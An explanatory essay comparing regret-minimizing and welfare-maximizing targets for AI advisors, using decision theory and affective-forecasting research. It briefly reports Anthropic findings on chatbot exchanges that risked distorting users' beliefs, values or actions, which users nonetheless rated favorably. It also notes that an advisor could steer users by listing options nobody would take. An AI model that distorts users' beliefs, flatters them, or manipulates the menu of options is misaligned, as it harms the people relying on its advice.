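# Should AI advisors minimize users' anticipated regret or maximize their realized welfare?

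## The two targets and the terms they rest on

An AI advisor is an AI system that makes recommendations or otherwise helps a person with choices in their own life, such as whether to change jobs, have surgery, invest savings or end a relationship. Its target could be the option the user is least likely to regret or the option that will make the user's life go best. These are often the same option. When they differ, the advisor's designers have to decide which target comes first.

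Requests for personal advice are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found about 38,000 requests for personal guidance in some 639,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude from March and April 2026, or 6%. Three-quarters of these requests concerned health, work, relationships or money. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots. Of all US adults, 20% use them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice.

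### One request, two answers

Suppose a former colleague has invited a user to help start a company, and she asks whether she should leave her current job to do it. The job is secure and she likes it well enough. She must answer by the end of the month.

Staying in the job is worth 50 units of welfare for certain. The venture has a 0.7 probability of success, which is worth 80 units, and a 0.3 probability of failure, which is worth 0 units. Zero is the lowest value on the scale for this decision and does not necessarily mean ruin.

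One advisor tells her to stay in her job. If she leaves and the venture fails, she will know that she gave up 50 units she could have kept. If she stays, she can miss out on at most 30 units, the amount by which a successful venture beats the job. Another advisor tells her to leave, because the venture is worth 56 units on average and the job is worth 50. Both advisors accept the same facts and odds and calculate correctly, but they disagree about what the advice is for.

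The units leave out any regret she may feel about her choice. This is a deliberate simplification, because regret itself makes a life go worse. *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) reviews research that links it to lower well-being and rumination. An advisor that aims only at welfare therefore still has a reason to consider regret, as one harm among others. Leaving regret out of the units lets anyone who wants to include that harm add it explicitly and count it only once.

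### Regret, disappointment, guilt and remorse

The psychologists Zeelenberg and Pieters define regret as the emotion people feel when they realize or imagine that they would be better off now had they decided differently. On their account, regret also requires that the person's own choice helped bring the situation about. People who feel it think they should have known better, want to kick themselves, and wish for a second chance. Because imagining a better outcome is enough, the user who stays in her job can regret it without ever learning how the venture would have gone.

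On the standard view, as Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, regret comes from comparing the outcome with the option the person turned down, while disappointment comes from comparing it with the outcome she had expected from the option she took. If the venture fails, the user regrets the 50 units she would have had in the old job and is disappointed about the 80 she was hoping for. The two feelings also lead people to act differently. When Zeelenberg and Pieters studied customers unhappy with a service, regret predicted that they would switch providers, and disappointment predicted that they would complain to the provider and tell other people.

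Guilt involves another person. Wagner, Handke and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Decision-Making Paradigm to Distinguish Guilt and Regret*, had 22 people play a long series of paired lotteries. The winnings and losses went to the player on half the trials and to a fund for a four-year-old girl who needed medical treatment on the other half. After each trial, the players saw what both lotteries had paid and rated their feelings. Unlike regret, guilt depended on the girl being the one affected. The sample is small, but earlier studies that used imagined scenarios and remembered events had found the same pattern for guilt. In the job example, the user could feel guilt as well as regret if her venture failed and her partner's savings were lost with it. The welfare units would not include the partner's loss, because they count only the user's own life.

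In *Cousins of Regret* (2017), the philosopher Adam Morton distinguishes regret from remorse, which is close to guilt, by the point of view a person imagines when looking back. In regret, she imagines a well-informed judge who thinks another action was preferable, perhaps on purely practical grounds. In remorse, she imagines the action from the position of somebody it affected, and she wants to change her character as well as her next decision. Morton doubts that the boundaries between these emotions run very deep, but one of his examples bears directly on advice. A person can regret not having learned the saxophone as a teenager while believing that she rightly spent the time on a more promising talent for sport. If so, regretting a choice does not by itself show that the choice was wrong.

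Psychologists also disagree about whether regret requires a free choice. Matarazzo and colleagues gave two groups of 336 people stories about a woman making an important career decision; in one study she kept her job and in the other she changed it. Participants attributed strong regret to her after both good and bad outcomes when circumstances had forced her decision, but only after bad outcomes when she had chosen freely. Judgments about a fictional character are weaker evidence than the feelings of people who have made such a decision, but they suggest that a user who stays in her job only because her family insists may regret it even if the job goes well. The same article describes scenario experiments by Connolly and colleagues in which people reported regret even when a computer made the decision, though personal responsibility made the regret stronger. Letting an AI advisor decide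 may therefore reduce a user's regret, but it might not eliminate it.

### Three things "minimize anticipated regret" can mean

Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel after making a choice. An advisor told to minimize it could do so in at least three ways, which can lead to different advice.

The advisor could work from the regret the user herself predicts. She writes that she would never forgive herself if the company failed, and the advisor takes her at her word. The advantage is that the advisor can simply ask her. Zeelenberg and Pieters, building on work by Janis and Mann, propose that people anticipate regret when a decision is difficult and important and when they expect to learn soon how both options turned out. The user's case fits, particularly if her colleague plans to launch the company with or without her, because she will then hear how it did even if she stays.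 Researchers disagree about whether anticipated regret is an emotion. Nico Frijda regarded it as a prediction about an emotion, while Zeelenberg and Pieters think it becomes an emotion once the prospect affects how the person feels now. If they are right, advice to stay could give the user relief this evening, but that relief would not be evidence of how she will feel in five years.

The advisor could instead make its own forecast of the regret she will feel. This target is experienced regret, the regret a person actually feels after choosing, which nobody can observe when the advice is given. Her prediction becomes one piece of evidence among several, and the advisor may set it aside if, say, people in her position who failed at a venture minded less than they had feared. The advisor also has to choose which point in time to forecast, because people tend to regret actions more in the short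 run and the paths they did not take more in the long run, according to research by Gilovich and Medvec that Zeelenberg and Pieters discuss. An advisor forecasting her feelings next spring could therefore recommend the job, while the same advisor forecasting her feelings at seventy could recommend the venture.

The remaining possibility has no feelings in it. In decision theory and machine learning, "regret" usually means a quantity, here called the shortfall: the gap between what an option yields and what the best available option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines it for an act *f* and a state of the world *i* as

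shortfall(*f*, *i*) = (highest yield of any available act in state *i*) − (yield of *f* in state *i*).

In the job example, suppose there either is or isn't demand for the company's product, whatever the user decides. If there is demand and she stayed, her shortfall is 80 − 50 = 30. If there is no demand and she left, her shortfall is 50 − 0 = 50. In the other two cases she took the better option, so her shortfall is zero.

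Savage called this quantity "loss". He knew that others called it "regret", but he objected that the word was too emotional and could mislead readers into thinking that the person must find out about the loss. If the user stays, and her colleague gives up on the company for lack of a partner, she may have missed 30 units without anyone ever knowing. An advisor that minimizes shortfall counts those 30 units in full, whereas one that minimizes felt regret can ignore them unless she is likely to find out or to dwell on what might have happened.

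A single conversation can contain three different values for "regret". The user expects to be devastated if the venture fails, the advisor expects her to be sorry for a few months, and the shortfall is 50 units in either case. A developer who describes a regret-minimizing method from the machine learning literature to users as a way to avoid regrets has confused the shortfall with the feeling, probably without noticing.

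### What the units of welfare measure

The other target is realized welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains a person's welfare as how well her life is going *for her*, as distinct from how morally good it is or how much it benefits other people. Philosophers usually sort accounts of what welfare consists in into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonist theories identify welfare with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories identify it with the fulfillment of the person's desires over her life. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people in their own right, with friendship and achievement as typical examples of the goods. The choice among these theories can change the numbers in the example. Ten years of long hours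 and worry in a company that finally succeeds might add little to the user's balance of pleasure but a great deal to her achievements. The figure of 80 is a placeholder for the value that the right account would give.

### Expected and realized welfare

Realized welfare is how well the person's life actually goes after the choice. This is presumably what the user cares about, but no advisor can maximize it directly, because that would require knowing beforehand whether the venture will succeed. An advisor can instead maximize expected welfare, which is the probability-weighted average of the welfare an option may bring, judged before the outcome is known. The venture's 56 units are an average of this kind, since the user will receive either 80 units or nothing.

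A good recommendation can therefore end badly. If ten users in this position follow the advice to leave, about three will end up with 0 units when they could have had 50, and each of the three can truthfully say that an AI system talked her out of a secure job. If 0.7 was a reasonable estimate, the advice was as sound for them as for the other seven. Conversely, an advisor that gave the venture a 0.7 chance when the evidence supported only 0.3 gave bad advice, even to the users whose companies flourished.

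Regret can track this difference to some extent. Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow a case from the economist Robert Sugden in which a man drives home from a party slightly drunk, arrives safely, and regrets it the next morning when he thinks about what could have happened. Since nothing went wrong, what he regrets is his bad decision. Zeelenberg and Pieters therefore separate regret about how a person decided from regret about how things turned out, and report that people feel less regret over decisions they can justify. A user who understood the odds and had good reasons for leaving her job is partly protected against regret if the company fails, but she will still compare her situation with the salary she gave up.

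Results can still help judge an advisor after the fact. A developer can learn almost nothing about whether 0.7 was the right estimate from one failed venture, but a good deal from several hundred comparable cases. A developer can also ask users to rate the advice once they know its consequences. These hindsight ratings can differ sharply from the ones users give on the spot. Anthropic searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, then ran the same analysis on conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave the moderately and severely risky exchanges a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Approval fell below average where the text suggested that a user had already acted on the system's value judgments or sent a message it had drafted, and some of those who had sent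 such messages wrote that they immediately regretted it. However, users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. The evidence is limited because people who volunteer ratings are not typical users, and an automated classifier inferred from the text alone who had acted on the advice.

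## How regret theory and minimax regret rank choices

An advisor that minimizes the shortfall may give the same advice as one that maximizes expected welfare, depending on how it combines the shortfalls from different states of the world. If it averages them, the two always agree. If it gives large shortfalls extra weight, or considers only the largest one, they can disagree.

### Averaging the shortfalls

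Take a fixed menu, meaning a fixed list of available options. In Savage's formula for the shortfall, write *B*(*i*) for the highest yield in state *i* and *u*(*f*, *i*) for the yield of option *f*, both in units of welfare. If state *i* has probability *p*(*i*), the average is

expected shortfall of *f* = Σ *p*(*i*) × [*B*(*i*) − *u*(*f*, *i*)] = Σ *p*(*i*) *B*(*i*) − Σ *p*(*i*) *u*(*f*, *i*).

The last sum is the expected welfare of *f*. The sum before it is the welfare a person would get on average if she always knew the state in advance and chose the best option for it, which is the same for every *f*. Expected shortfall is therefore a constant minus expected welfare, so the option with the smallest expected shortfall also has the largest expected welfare.

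In the job example, the best available outcome is 80 if there is demand for the product and 50 if there isn't, so the constant is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71. Staying has an expected welfare of 50 and an expected shortfall of 21. Leaving has an expected welfare of 56 and an expected shortfall of 15, so it is better by 6 on both measures.

The proof assumes that the user's choice does not change the probabilities of the states. If joining the company made demand more likely, the constant would differ between the options, and the two measures could rank them differently. The advisor would then have to redescribe the states, for example as "there will be demand if she joins", for the identity to apply again.

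The identity also applies to one kind of felt regret. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, models a person whose regret is proportional to the shortfall and who wants as much welfare minus regret as possible. If each unit of shortfall causes the user *K* units of regret, staying is worth 50 − 21*K* to her and leaving is worth 56 − 15*K*. Leaving is better by 6 + 6*K*, so it is the better choice at every *K*. Someone who suffers badly from regret, but in proportion to what she missed, should therefore take the same advice as someone who never feels it. An advisor also cannot tell these two people apart by watching what they choose from a given menu.

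Developers who train AI systems on human preferences use the word "regret" for a related quantity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs or short stretches of behavior, and an algorithm infers what they value from these comparisons. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, contrast two assumptions about the comparisons. People may prefer the stretch that earned more reward, or the one with less regret, meaning that it departed less from the best possible decisions. In one example, two agents each take two steps on a grid and lose one point per step. One walks toward the goal and the other walks away from it. Both have earned −2, but the agent that walked away has a regret of 4 and the other has 0. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues found that the regret assumption fitted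 a set of human preferences better.

This regret compares a decision with the best decision given the odds. It is not a feeling, and unlike Savage's shortfall, it does not depend on luck. Leaving the job therefore has a regret of 0 even if the venture fails, and staying has a regret of 6.

### When large regrets get extra weight

The identity fails once a regret twice as large counts for more than twice as much. For example, if the shortfalls are squared before averaging, with the same odds and welfare figures, staying scores 0.7 × 30² = 630 and leaving scores 0.3 × 50² = 750. Staying is now the better choice because its score is lower. Squaring makes a shortfall of 50 count 2.8 times as much as a shortfall of 30, so the lower probability of the larger shortfall no longer offsets its size.

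In separate papers in 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and the decision theorist David Bell made this kind of regret aversion the basis of a theory of choice, known as regret theory. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell suggested that expected utility theory appears to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. People may also care about regret and be willing to give up some financial return to avoid it.

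Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, give the formulas. Suppose a person gets *x* when the other option would have given her *y*. Her modified utility is

*u*(*x*) + *R*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)).

Here *u*(*x*) is the utility of *x* itself, which Loomes and Sugden describe as what she would get from *x* if it came to her without her having chosen it. The function *R* subtracts something for regret when *x* is worse than *y*, and can add something for rejoicing when *x* is better. To compare two options in a given state, she takes the difference between their modified utilities. If the plain utilities differ by *d*, the modified utilities differ by

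*Q*(*d*) = *d* + *R*(*d*) − *R*(−*d*).

She prefers option *f* to option *g* if the probability-weighted average of *Q*(*u*(*f*, *i*) − *u*(*g*, *i*)) over the states is positive. Because *Q*(−*d*) = −*Q*(*d*), an advantage for one option counts as an equal disadvantage for the other.

If *Q* is a straight line, the theory reduces to expected utility. Its distinctive predictions come from assuming that *Q* is convex for positive differences, meaning that the curve gets steeper as the difference grows. A single difference of 50 then outweighs five differences of 10. In the job example, the user should leave if 0.7 × *Q*(30) is greater than 0.3 × *Q*(50), which is true when *Q*(50) is less than about 2.33 times *Q*(30). With a straight line the ratio is about 1.67, so the advice changes only if *Q* is convex enough to raise the ratio above 2.33.

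An advisor that minimizes squared shortfalls uses welfare only to measure regret. A more reasonable advisor would give regret some weight and subtract it from welfare. Suppose it subtracts *k* times the squared shortfall, and the user will learn how the company did even if she stays. Then staying is worth 50 − 630*k* and leaving is worth 56 − 750*k*. Leaving is better by 6 − 120*k*, so the advice changes to staying when *k* exceeds 0.05. In the notation of regret theory, *Q*(*d*) is *d* + *kd*² for positive differences. At *k* = 0.05, *Q*(30) is 75 and *Q*(50) is 175, giving the ratio of 2.33 at which the options tie.

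A *k* of 0.05 is high. Regret after a failed venture would then subtract 0.05 × 50² = 125 units, on top of the 50 units the user gave up by leaving, making the regret two and a half times as bad as the loss itself. At a *k* of 0.01, regret after failure still subtracts 25 units, but the venture's lead falls only from 6 to 4.8. The squared form is only one possibility, and a steeper curve would reverse the advice sooner. Still, it is worth doing this calculation before concluding that a user's fear of regret should determine the advice.

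Bleichrodt and colleagues measured the shape of *Q* in 82 students in Rotterdam. They first used a series of choices between gambles to find sums of money that each student treated as equally spaced in utility. For the median student, the first two sums were €200 and €390, and the fifth step ended at €1,220. They then offered pairs of gambles in which one gamble was better by two steps with probability *p* and worse by one step otherwise. Someone with a straight *Q* is indifferent between the gambles when *p* is one third. A student who was indifferent at a lower *p* gave a two-step difference more than twice the weight of a one-step difference. The researchers repeated this with larger differences to trace the whole curve.

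*Q* was convex for most of the students and for the group as a whole, as regret theory predicts, although some of their choices fitted neither utility nor regret. The experiment also avoided a problem Starmer and Sugden had found in earlier tests, where much of the apparent support for regret theory could arise because people give an event more weight when a question splits it into two. One student in ten played one of their choices for real money. The experiment is decent evidence that regret aversion exists, but an advisor cannot work out what value of *k* to use for a career from gambles over several hundred euros.

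Giving large regrets extra weight doesn't always favor the safe option. Suppose the venture had a 0.1 chance of being worth 200 units and a 0.9 chance of being worth 30. Its expected welfare would be 47, compared with the job's 50. But the user may miss out on 150 units if she stays, and can lose at most 20 if she leaves. The squared shortfalls average 2,250 for staying and 360 for leaving, so an advisor that minimizes them would recommend the venture even though it is worse for her on average. Gollier (2016), in *Aversion to risk of regret and preference for positively skewed risks*, shows more generally that people who are more averse to the risk of regret can be more willing to choose a risky option over a safe one. The positively skewed risks in the title are those with a small chance of a very good outcome, such as lottery tickets.

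### Choosing without probabilities

Unlike regret theory, Savage's minimax regret doesn't require probabilities. The advisor finds each option's largest shortfall across all states, then recommends the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 30 for staying and 50 for leaving, so the advisor recommends staying.

Minimax regret would recommend staying in the job even if the venture had a 0.99 chance of success and an expected welfare of 79. This is bad advice for a user who has a decent estimate of the odds. The case for minimax regret depends on situations where nobody has such an estimate. It has some appeal there because it is less pessimistic than maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Maximin recommends the job however good a successful venture would be, while minimax regret switches to the venture once success is worth more than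 100 units.

In most real cases, the advisor knows something about the odds but not the exact probabilities. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, discuss a rule for these cases called minimax expected regret. The advisor keeps a set of possible probabilities, calculates each option's expected shortfall under each of them, and recommends the option whose highest expected shortfall is lowest. If *p* is the probability of success, the expected shortfall is 30*p* for staying and 50(1 − *p*) for leaving. If the advisor knows only that *p* is between 0.5 and 0.8, the highest expected shortfall is 24 for staying and 25 for leaving, so it recommends staying. If better evidence raises the lower bound to 0.6, the highest expected shortfall for leaving falls to 20, and the advisor recommends leaving instead.

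Allowing every *p* from 0 to 1 gives Savage's rule, and allowing only *p* = 0.7 gives the same advice as maximizing expected welfare. Much of the disagreement between the two targets can therefore come from how much the advisor knows about the odds rather than from how much it cares about regret. Halpern and Leung also propose attaching a weight to each probability in the set. Probabilities that fit new evidence gain weight relative to the others, so the advisor can learn from experience without committing to a single estimate at the start.

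### How the list of options changes the advice

A shortfall depends on the best available option, so it can change when options are added or removed. Suppose the colleague also offers the user the chance to buy the whole company with a large loan against her home. This would be worth 110 units if there is demand for the product and −100 if there isn't, far worse than the ordinary failure that counted as zero.

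| Option | Welfare if there is demand | Welfare if there is no demand | Expected welfare | Largest shortfall without the buyout | Largest shortfall with the buyout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the job | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Join the venture | 80 | 0 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| Buy the company | 110 | −100 | 47 | n/a | 150 |

The buyout has the lowest expected welfare and the largest possible shortfall, so neither kind of advisor would recommend it. But adding it as an option raises the largest possible shortfall from staying in the job from 30 units to 60, so an advisor using minimax regret switches from recommending the job to recommending the venture. The expected welfare of those two options does not change.

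The same is true of squared shortfalls, which average 2,520 for staying and 1,380 for joining when the buyout is available. If regret lowers an option's value by *k* times its average squared shortfall, joining the venture now scores 6 + 1,140*k* higher than staying, so no amount of regret aversion would make staying the better choice.

Another unattractive option can reverse the advice again. Suppose the advisor also mentions a job with an established competitor, worth 75 units if the new product finds no demand and 0 if it does. Its expected welfare is only 22.5. But the largest shortfall from joining the venture rises to 75, while the largest from staying remains 60, so minimax regret again recommends staying. A developer could steer users toward a particular option by having the advisor list others that nobody would take, and everything the advisor said about the options could be true.

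Minimax regret here violates what Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls Expansion Consistency, the principle that adding an option should not change how two other options rank against each other. Defenders of minimax regret can reply that its rivals also have problems. The Laplace rule, for example, treats all states as equally likely when nobody knows the odds. In the original job example, this gives the venture an expected welfare of 40, so the advice is to stay. If the advisor splits "demand" into "demand at home" and "demand only abroad", there are three states, the venture's expected welfare rises to 53, and the advice is to leave.

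Gustafsson proves that any rule for choosing without probabilities must violate at least one of five plausible conditions: Expansion Consistency, transitivity, indifference to splitting a state in two, indifference to swapping the outcomes of two states when neither is more probable, and preference for an option that is never worse and sometimes better. This is a good reason for an advisor to use even a rough estimate of the odds when it has one. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats dependence on irrelevant options as the behavioral sign that a person faces ambiguity, meaning that she can't settle on one set of probabilities.

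Options can also disappear. Suppose the buyout offer expires on Friday. An advisor that applies minimax regret only to the options still open will tell the user on Thursday to join the venture and on Saturday to stay in her job, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. Halpern and Leung prove that, if no new information arrives, an advisor can avoid such reversals by continuing to measure shortfalls against the expired options. If new information does arrive, the advisor still has to include the expired options, but doing so is not enough to prevent reversals.

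Theorists disagree about whether this is reasonable. Consequentialists think it is irrational to care about opportunities that are no longer available. Halpern and Leung answer that people do care about them, for instance when they compare a new job with what a different career might have offered. In practice, an advisor that talks to the same user over several months shouldn't change its advice just because an offer she was never going to accept has lapsed.

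The menu also affects how much regret the user feels, even when it doesn't affect her choice. In Sarver's model, a person with only one option has nothing to regret. If the colleague had never called, the user would have had her 50 units and no regret. After the call, her best choice is to join the venture, which is worth 56 − 15*K* to her. If *K* is above 0.4, the invitation has made her worse off. Sarver's example is a diner who might prefer to book a restaurant that serves only chicken over one that serves both chicken and beef, although she expects to like beef more.

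This seems to give an advisor a reason to keep its lists short. In Sarver's model, adding an option that is worse in expectation than one already on the menu never helps and sometimes hurts, so the best list would contain only the best option. But the model assumes that the person ranks her options correctly and learns nothing more before she chooses. A real user knows things about her life that the advisor doesn't, so the option it ranks third may be the right one for her. If the advisor leaves that option out, she may also hear about it later from somebody else and regret relying on the advisor. A sensible compromise is to list every option she might reasonably want and no others, and to keep the ones she won't take from affecting how the rest are ranked.

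### Is it rational to choose this way?

Regret theory has a further consequence that many decision theorists find hard to accept. Suppose a user has three job offers whose value depends on which of three equally likely technologies succeeds. Offer A would be worth 10, 20 or 30 units if the first, second or third technology succeeds, respectively. In the same order, offer B would be worth 20, 30 or 10, and offer C would be worth 30, 10 or 20. Each offer has an expected welfare of 20 units.

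A is worse than B by 10 in two states and better by 20 in the third. With a convex *Q*, the single difference of 20 outweighs the two differences of 10, so she prefers A. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to A. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

The standard objection is that someone could exploit her with a money pump. If she holds offer A, she will pay a small fee to exchange it for C, another to exchange C for B, and another to exchange B for A. She ends up with the offer she started with and has paid three fees. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires such arguments to show that the person ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what decision problem she was facing. A defender of regret theory therefore can't blame the loss on her failure to foresee the trades.

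Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), extend the theory to choices among more than two options, and show that a person with circular preferences then does not get caught in an endless cycle or lose all her money. The job offers suggest why. When all three are available, the best outcome in every state is 30 units, and each offer falls short of it by 0 in one state, 10 in another and 20 in the third. No offer gives her more to regret than the others, so she has no reason to pay for an exchange.

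Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* helps this defense. One version of the money-pump argument claims that a person with circular preferences cannot make a stable choice from all three options at once. Levy observes that this assumes her preferences between pairs carry over to a choice among all three. A regret theorist can reject that assumption, because a third option gives the person something else to regret. This reply protects her from the money pump by letting the menu affect her preferences, but that also lets an advisor change its recommendation by mentioning options she won't take.

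Researchers still disagree about whether regret theory is a good guide to how people should decide. Bleichrodt and colleagues list Loomes, Sugden, Bell, Anand and Fishburn among those who have defended regret theory or intransitive choice as such a guide, and note that others reject the theory because it allows intransitive preferences. They also point out that their method is useful whichever side is right, because it measures how much a person values the outcomes separately from how much regret affects her choices. An advisor could therefore use her valuation of the outcomes and leave out the effect of regret.

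An advisor that maximizes welfare can avoid this question by treating the user's felt regret as one more harm, measured by how much it would hurt her and not by what she would pay to avoid it. The 30 units she misses if she stays and the company succeeds are not part of that harm, because the comparison between 50 and 80 already includes them. The menu could still affect this advisor's recommendation, but only by affecting her feelings. A rejected buyout would matter if she would spend years thinking about it, but would make almost no difference if she would forget it within a week. Under minimax regret, it would change the advice even if she would soon forget it.

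## How well people predict their own regret

A user who says that a failed venture would haunt her for years is making an affective forecast, a prediction of her own future feelings. Psychologists test these forecasts by comparing them with the feelings people report after the event. Most of these studies find that people overestimate their regret, but some find that people underestimate it.

Errors of this kind can change the advice. Before counting regret, the venture is better than the job by 6 units on average. Suppose the user would feel regret only if she left and the venture failed, which has a probability of 0.3. Leaving is then the better choice as long as that regret would reduce her welfare by less than 20 units, because 0.3 × 20 = 6. If she predicts a loss of 30 units but would actually lose only 15, an advisor that relies on her prediction will wrongly tell her to stay.

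### Near misses

People expect to regret a narrow loss more than a wide one. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) compared this expectation with experience in four studies. *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008) describes in detail the game used in the first study, which was based on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Students arranged household products by price in two different orders, then picked the order they thought more likely to win a prize. The loss was narrow if the order they turned down was correct, and wide if both orders were wrong. Students who only imagined losing expected more regret from a narrow loss, but students who actually lost felt no more regret after a narrow loss than after a wide one.

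The other three studies took place in the subway. Riders predicted that they would feel more regret, and blame themselves more, if they narrowly missed a train than if they missed it by a wide margin. But riders who had narrowly missed a train reported no more regret than those who had missed one by a wide margin.

Gilbert and colleagues think people overestimate their future regret because they underestimate how readily they will avoid blaming themselves. A rider who misses a train by seconds can blame a slow ticket machine or the crowd on the stairs, but she doesn't foresee this when she imagines missing it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) treat such rationalization as part of a "psychological immune system" that helps people think better of whatever has happened to them. In an earlier experiment they describe, an unflattering personality assessment upset participants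 less when it came from a computer than when it came from a clinician, presumably because a computer's assessment is easier to dismiss. People who only predicted their reaction expected to be equally upset by both.

Attention may also affect how well people predict regret. *Roads not taken disappear more quickly than we realize* (Medical Xpress, 2008) describes research, presented by Daniel Gilbert, in which people predicting their enjoyment of an experience compared it with the alternatives, but tended not to think about the alternatives once they were having it. Regret depends on this comparison. Tonight the user can compare her old job with a failed company, but in three years she may be busy with something else.

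The 2004 studies show that people exaggerate how much more they will regret a near miss than a clear one. This is a narrower conclusion than "people overestimate regret". Gilbert and colleagues accept that the margin can matter. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Do we work too hard to avoid regret?*, they cite a study of Olympic athletes in which bronze medalists looked happier than silver medalists, who had come closer to winning gold. The 2004 finding applies most directly to a venture that almost succeeds, such as a company that runs out of money a month before its first big order. It is weaker evidence that a user is wrong to fear failure in general.

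### When people underestimate regret

Fernandez-Duque and Landers suspected that the first of the 2004 studies had made losing too easy to accept, because the experimenters had offered losers a small consolation prize that might have let them see the loss as a minor win. Fernandez-Duque and Landers reran the game without the consolation prize. Some of their 92 students played for $10 and lost, while others imagined losing. All marked their regret on a line 225 millimeters long.

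Students who imagined a narrow loss marked 104 on average, and students who experienced one marked 146. For wide losses, the averages were 69 for those who imagined the loss and 66 for those who experienced it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students therefore underestimated their regret after a narrow loss, where Gilbert and colleagues had found that people overestimated it. Lack of involvement doesn't seem to explain this, because another group who took part as real contestants before predicting their regret expected even less, averaging 87.

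The students' behavior was consistent with their ratings. They then played a card game in which turning an extra card could win them a dollar or lose them everything they had won so far. Of the students who had actually lost narrowly, 78% declined to turn an extra card, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined the loss.

However, these figures leave out 12 of the 30 students who experienced the narrow loss, because those 12 suspected that the games were rigged or that they wouldn't be paid. They marked only 95 on average. Including them would lower the average for a real narrow loss to about 125, roughly halving the gap between prediction and experience. People can also avoid blaming themselves for a loss by deciding that the game was unfair, so the exclusions may have removed some of the rationalization that Gilbert and colleagues described.

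Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found errors in both directions. People who made reasonably high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. Students whose coursework earned higher marks than they expected felt slightly more regret than they had predicted, though the difference was only marginally significant. Students have little to regret about a good mark, so the second result is weak evidence of how people react to failure.

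The same students also overestimated how much they would rejoice. Sevdalis and Harvey conclude that people should discount both the regret and the rejoicing they anticipate. If an advisor discounted only the user's dread of failure and accepted her predicted joy at success, it would push her toward the venture. But the two may not deserve equal discounts. In *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues found that gamblers overestimated how much they would dwell on their losses. They concluded that losses outweigh gains more in people's forecasts than in their experience.

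Some of the disagreement may come from treating regret as a single thing. It includes both the thought that another choice would have been better and a feeling, such as wanting to kick oneself. Before playing a guessing game for entry into a drawing for a $25 gift card, 51 students at Central Washington University predicted how strongly they would experience each. The game was rigged so that everyone lost. On a seven-point scale, their predictions of the feeling averaged 3.31, and their ratings after the game averaged 2.98. For the thought, the averages were 5.13 and 5.04, a difference too small to show a real error. In a second experiment, people overestimated their regret if they first wrote about the feelings they would have after losing, but showed no clear error if they first wrote about their thoughts.

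The stakes were tiny, but the result suggests that an advisor could question the user better by first asking what she would think of her decision if the venture failed, and only then asking how bad she would feel.

### How the question affects the forecast

Most evidence on major life events concerns general unhappiness rather than regret. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) review studies in which people overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a romantic relationship ended, and academics overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure. These events resemble the decisions people bring to an AI advisor more closely than a pricing game does, although people often don't choose to break up and don't choose to be denied tenure.

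Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and artifact* (2012) that the usual procedure makes people's forecasts of their feelings look less accurate than they are. A researcher asks a person how she will feel in general after an event, such as her candidate losing an election. She may take this to mean how she will feel *about the election*. When the researcher later asks how she feels in general, her answer also reflects her work, her family and the weather. Her forecast will look exaggerated even if she correctly predicted her feelings about the election.

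The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate the emotional effect of events. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues omitted many studies that contradicted its findings, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them, and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern of results stayed the same after they made the proposed exclusions and coding changes.

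The dispute is mainly about how strong feelings are at first. According to Wilson and Gilbert, Levine and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how long their feelings last. For a career decision, how long bad feelings last probably matters more than how strong they are in the first week.

An election study also suggests that the error persists even when the question is clearer. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, asked supporters of John McCain how happy they would be *about the outcome* a week after the 2008 US presidential election if Barack Obama won. On a nine-point scale, 73 supporters predicted an average of 1.89 and later reported 2.73, which means they were still unhappy but less so than they had expected.

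The criticism also applies less to the regret experiments, because the students in the pricing game rated their regret about a specific loss. But it is a reason for an advisor to ask precise questions. A user who is asked "How will you feel in a year if this fails?" could answer about the failure or about her whole life at that point, and the advisor can learn how much her welfare would suffer only from the second answer.

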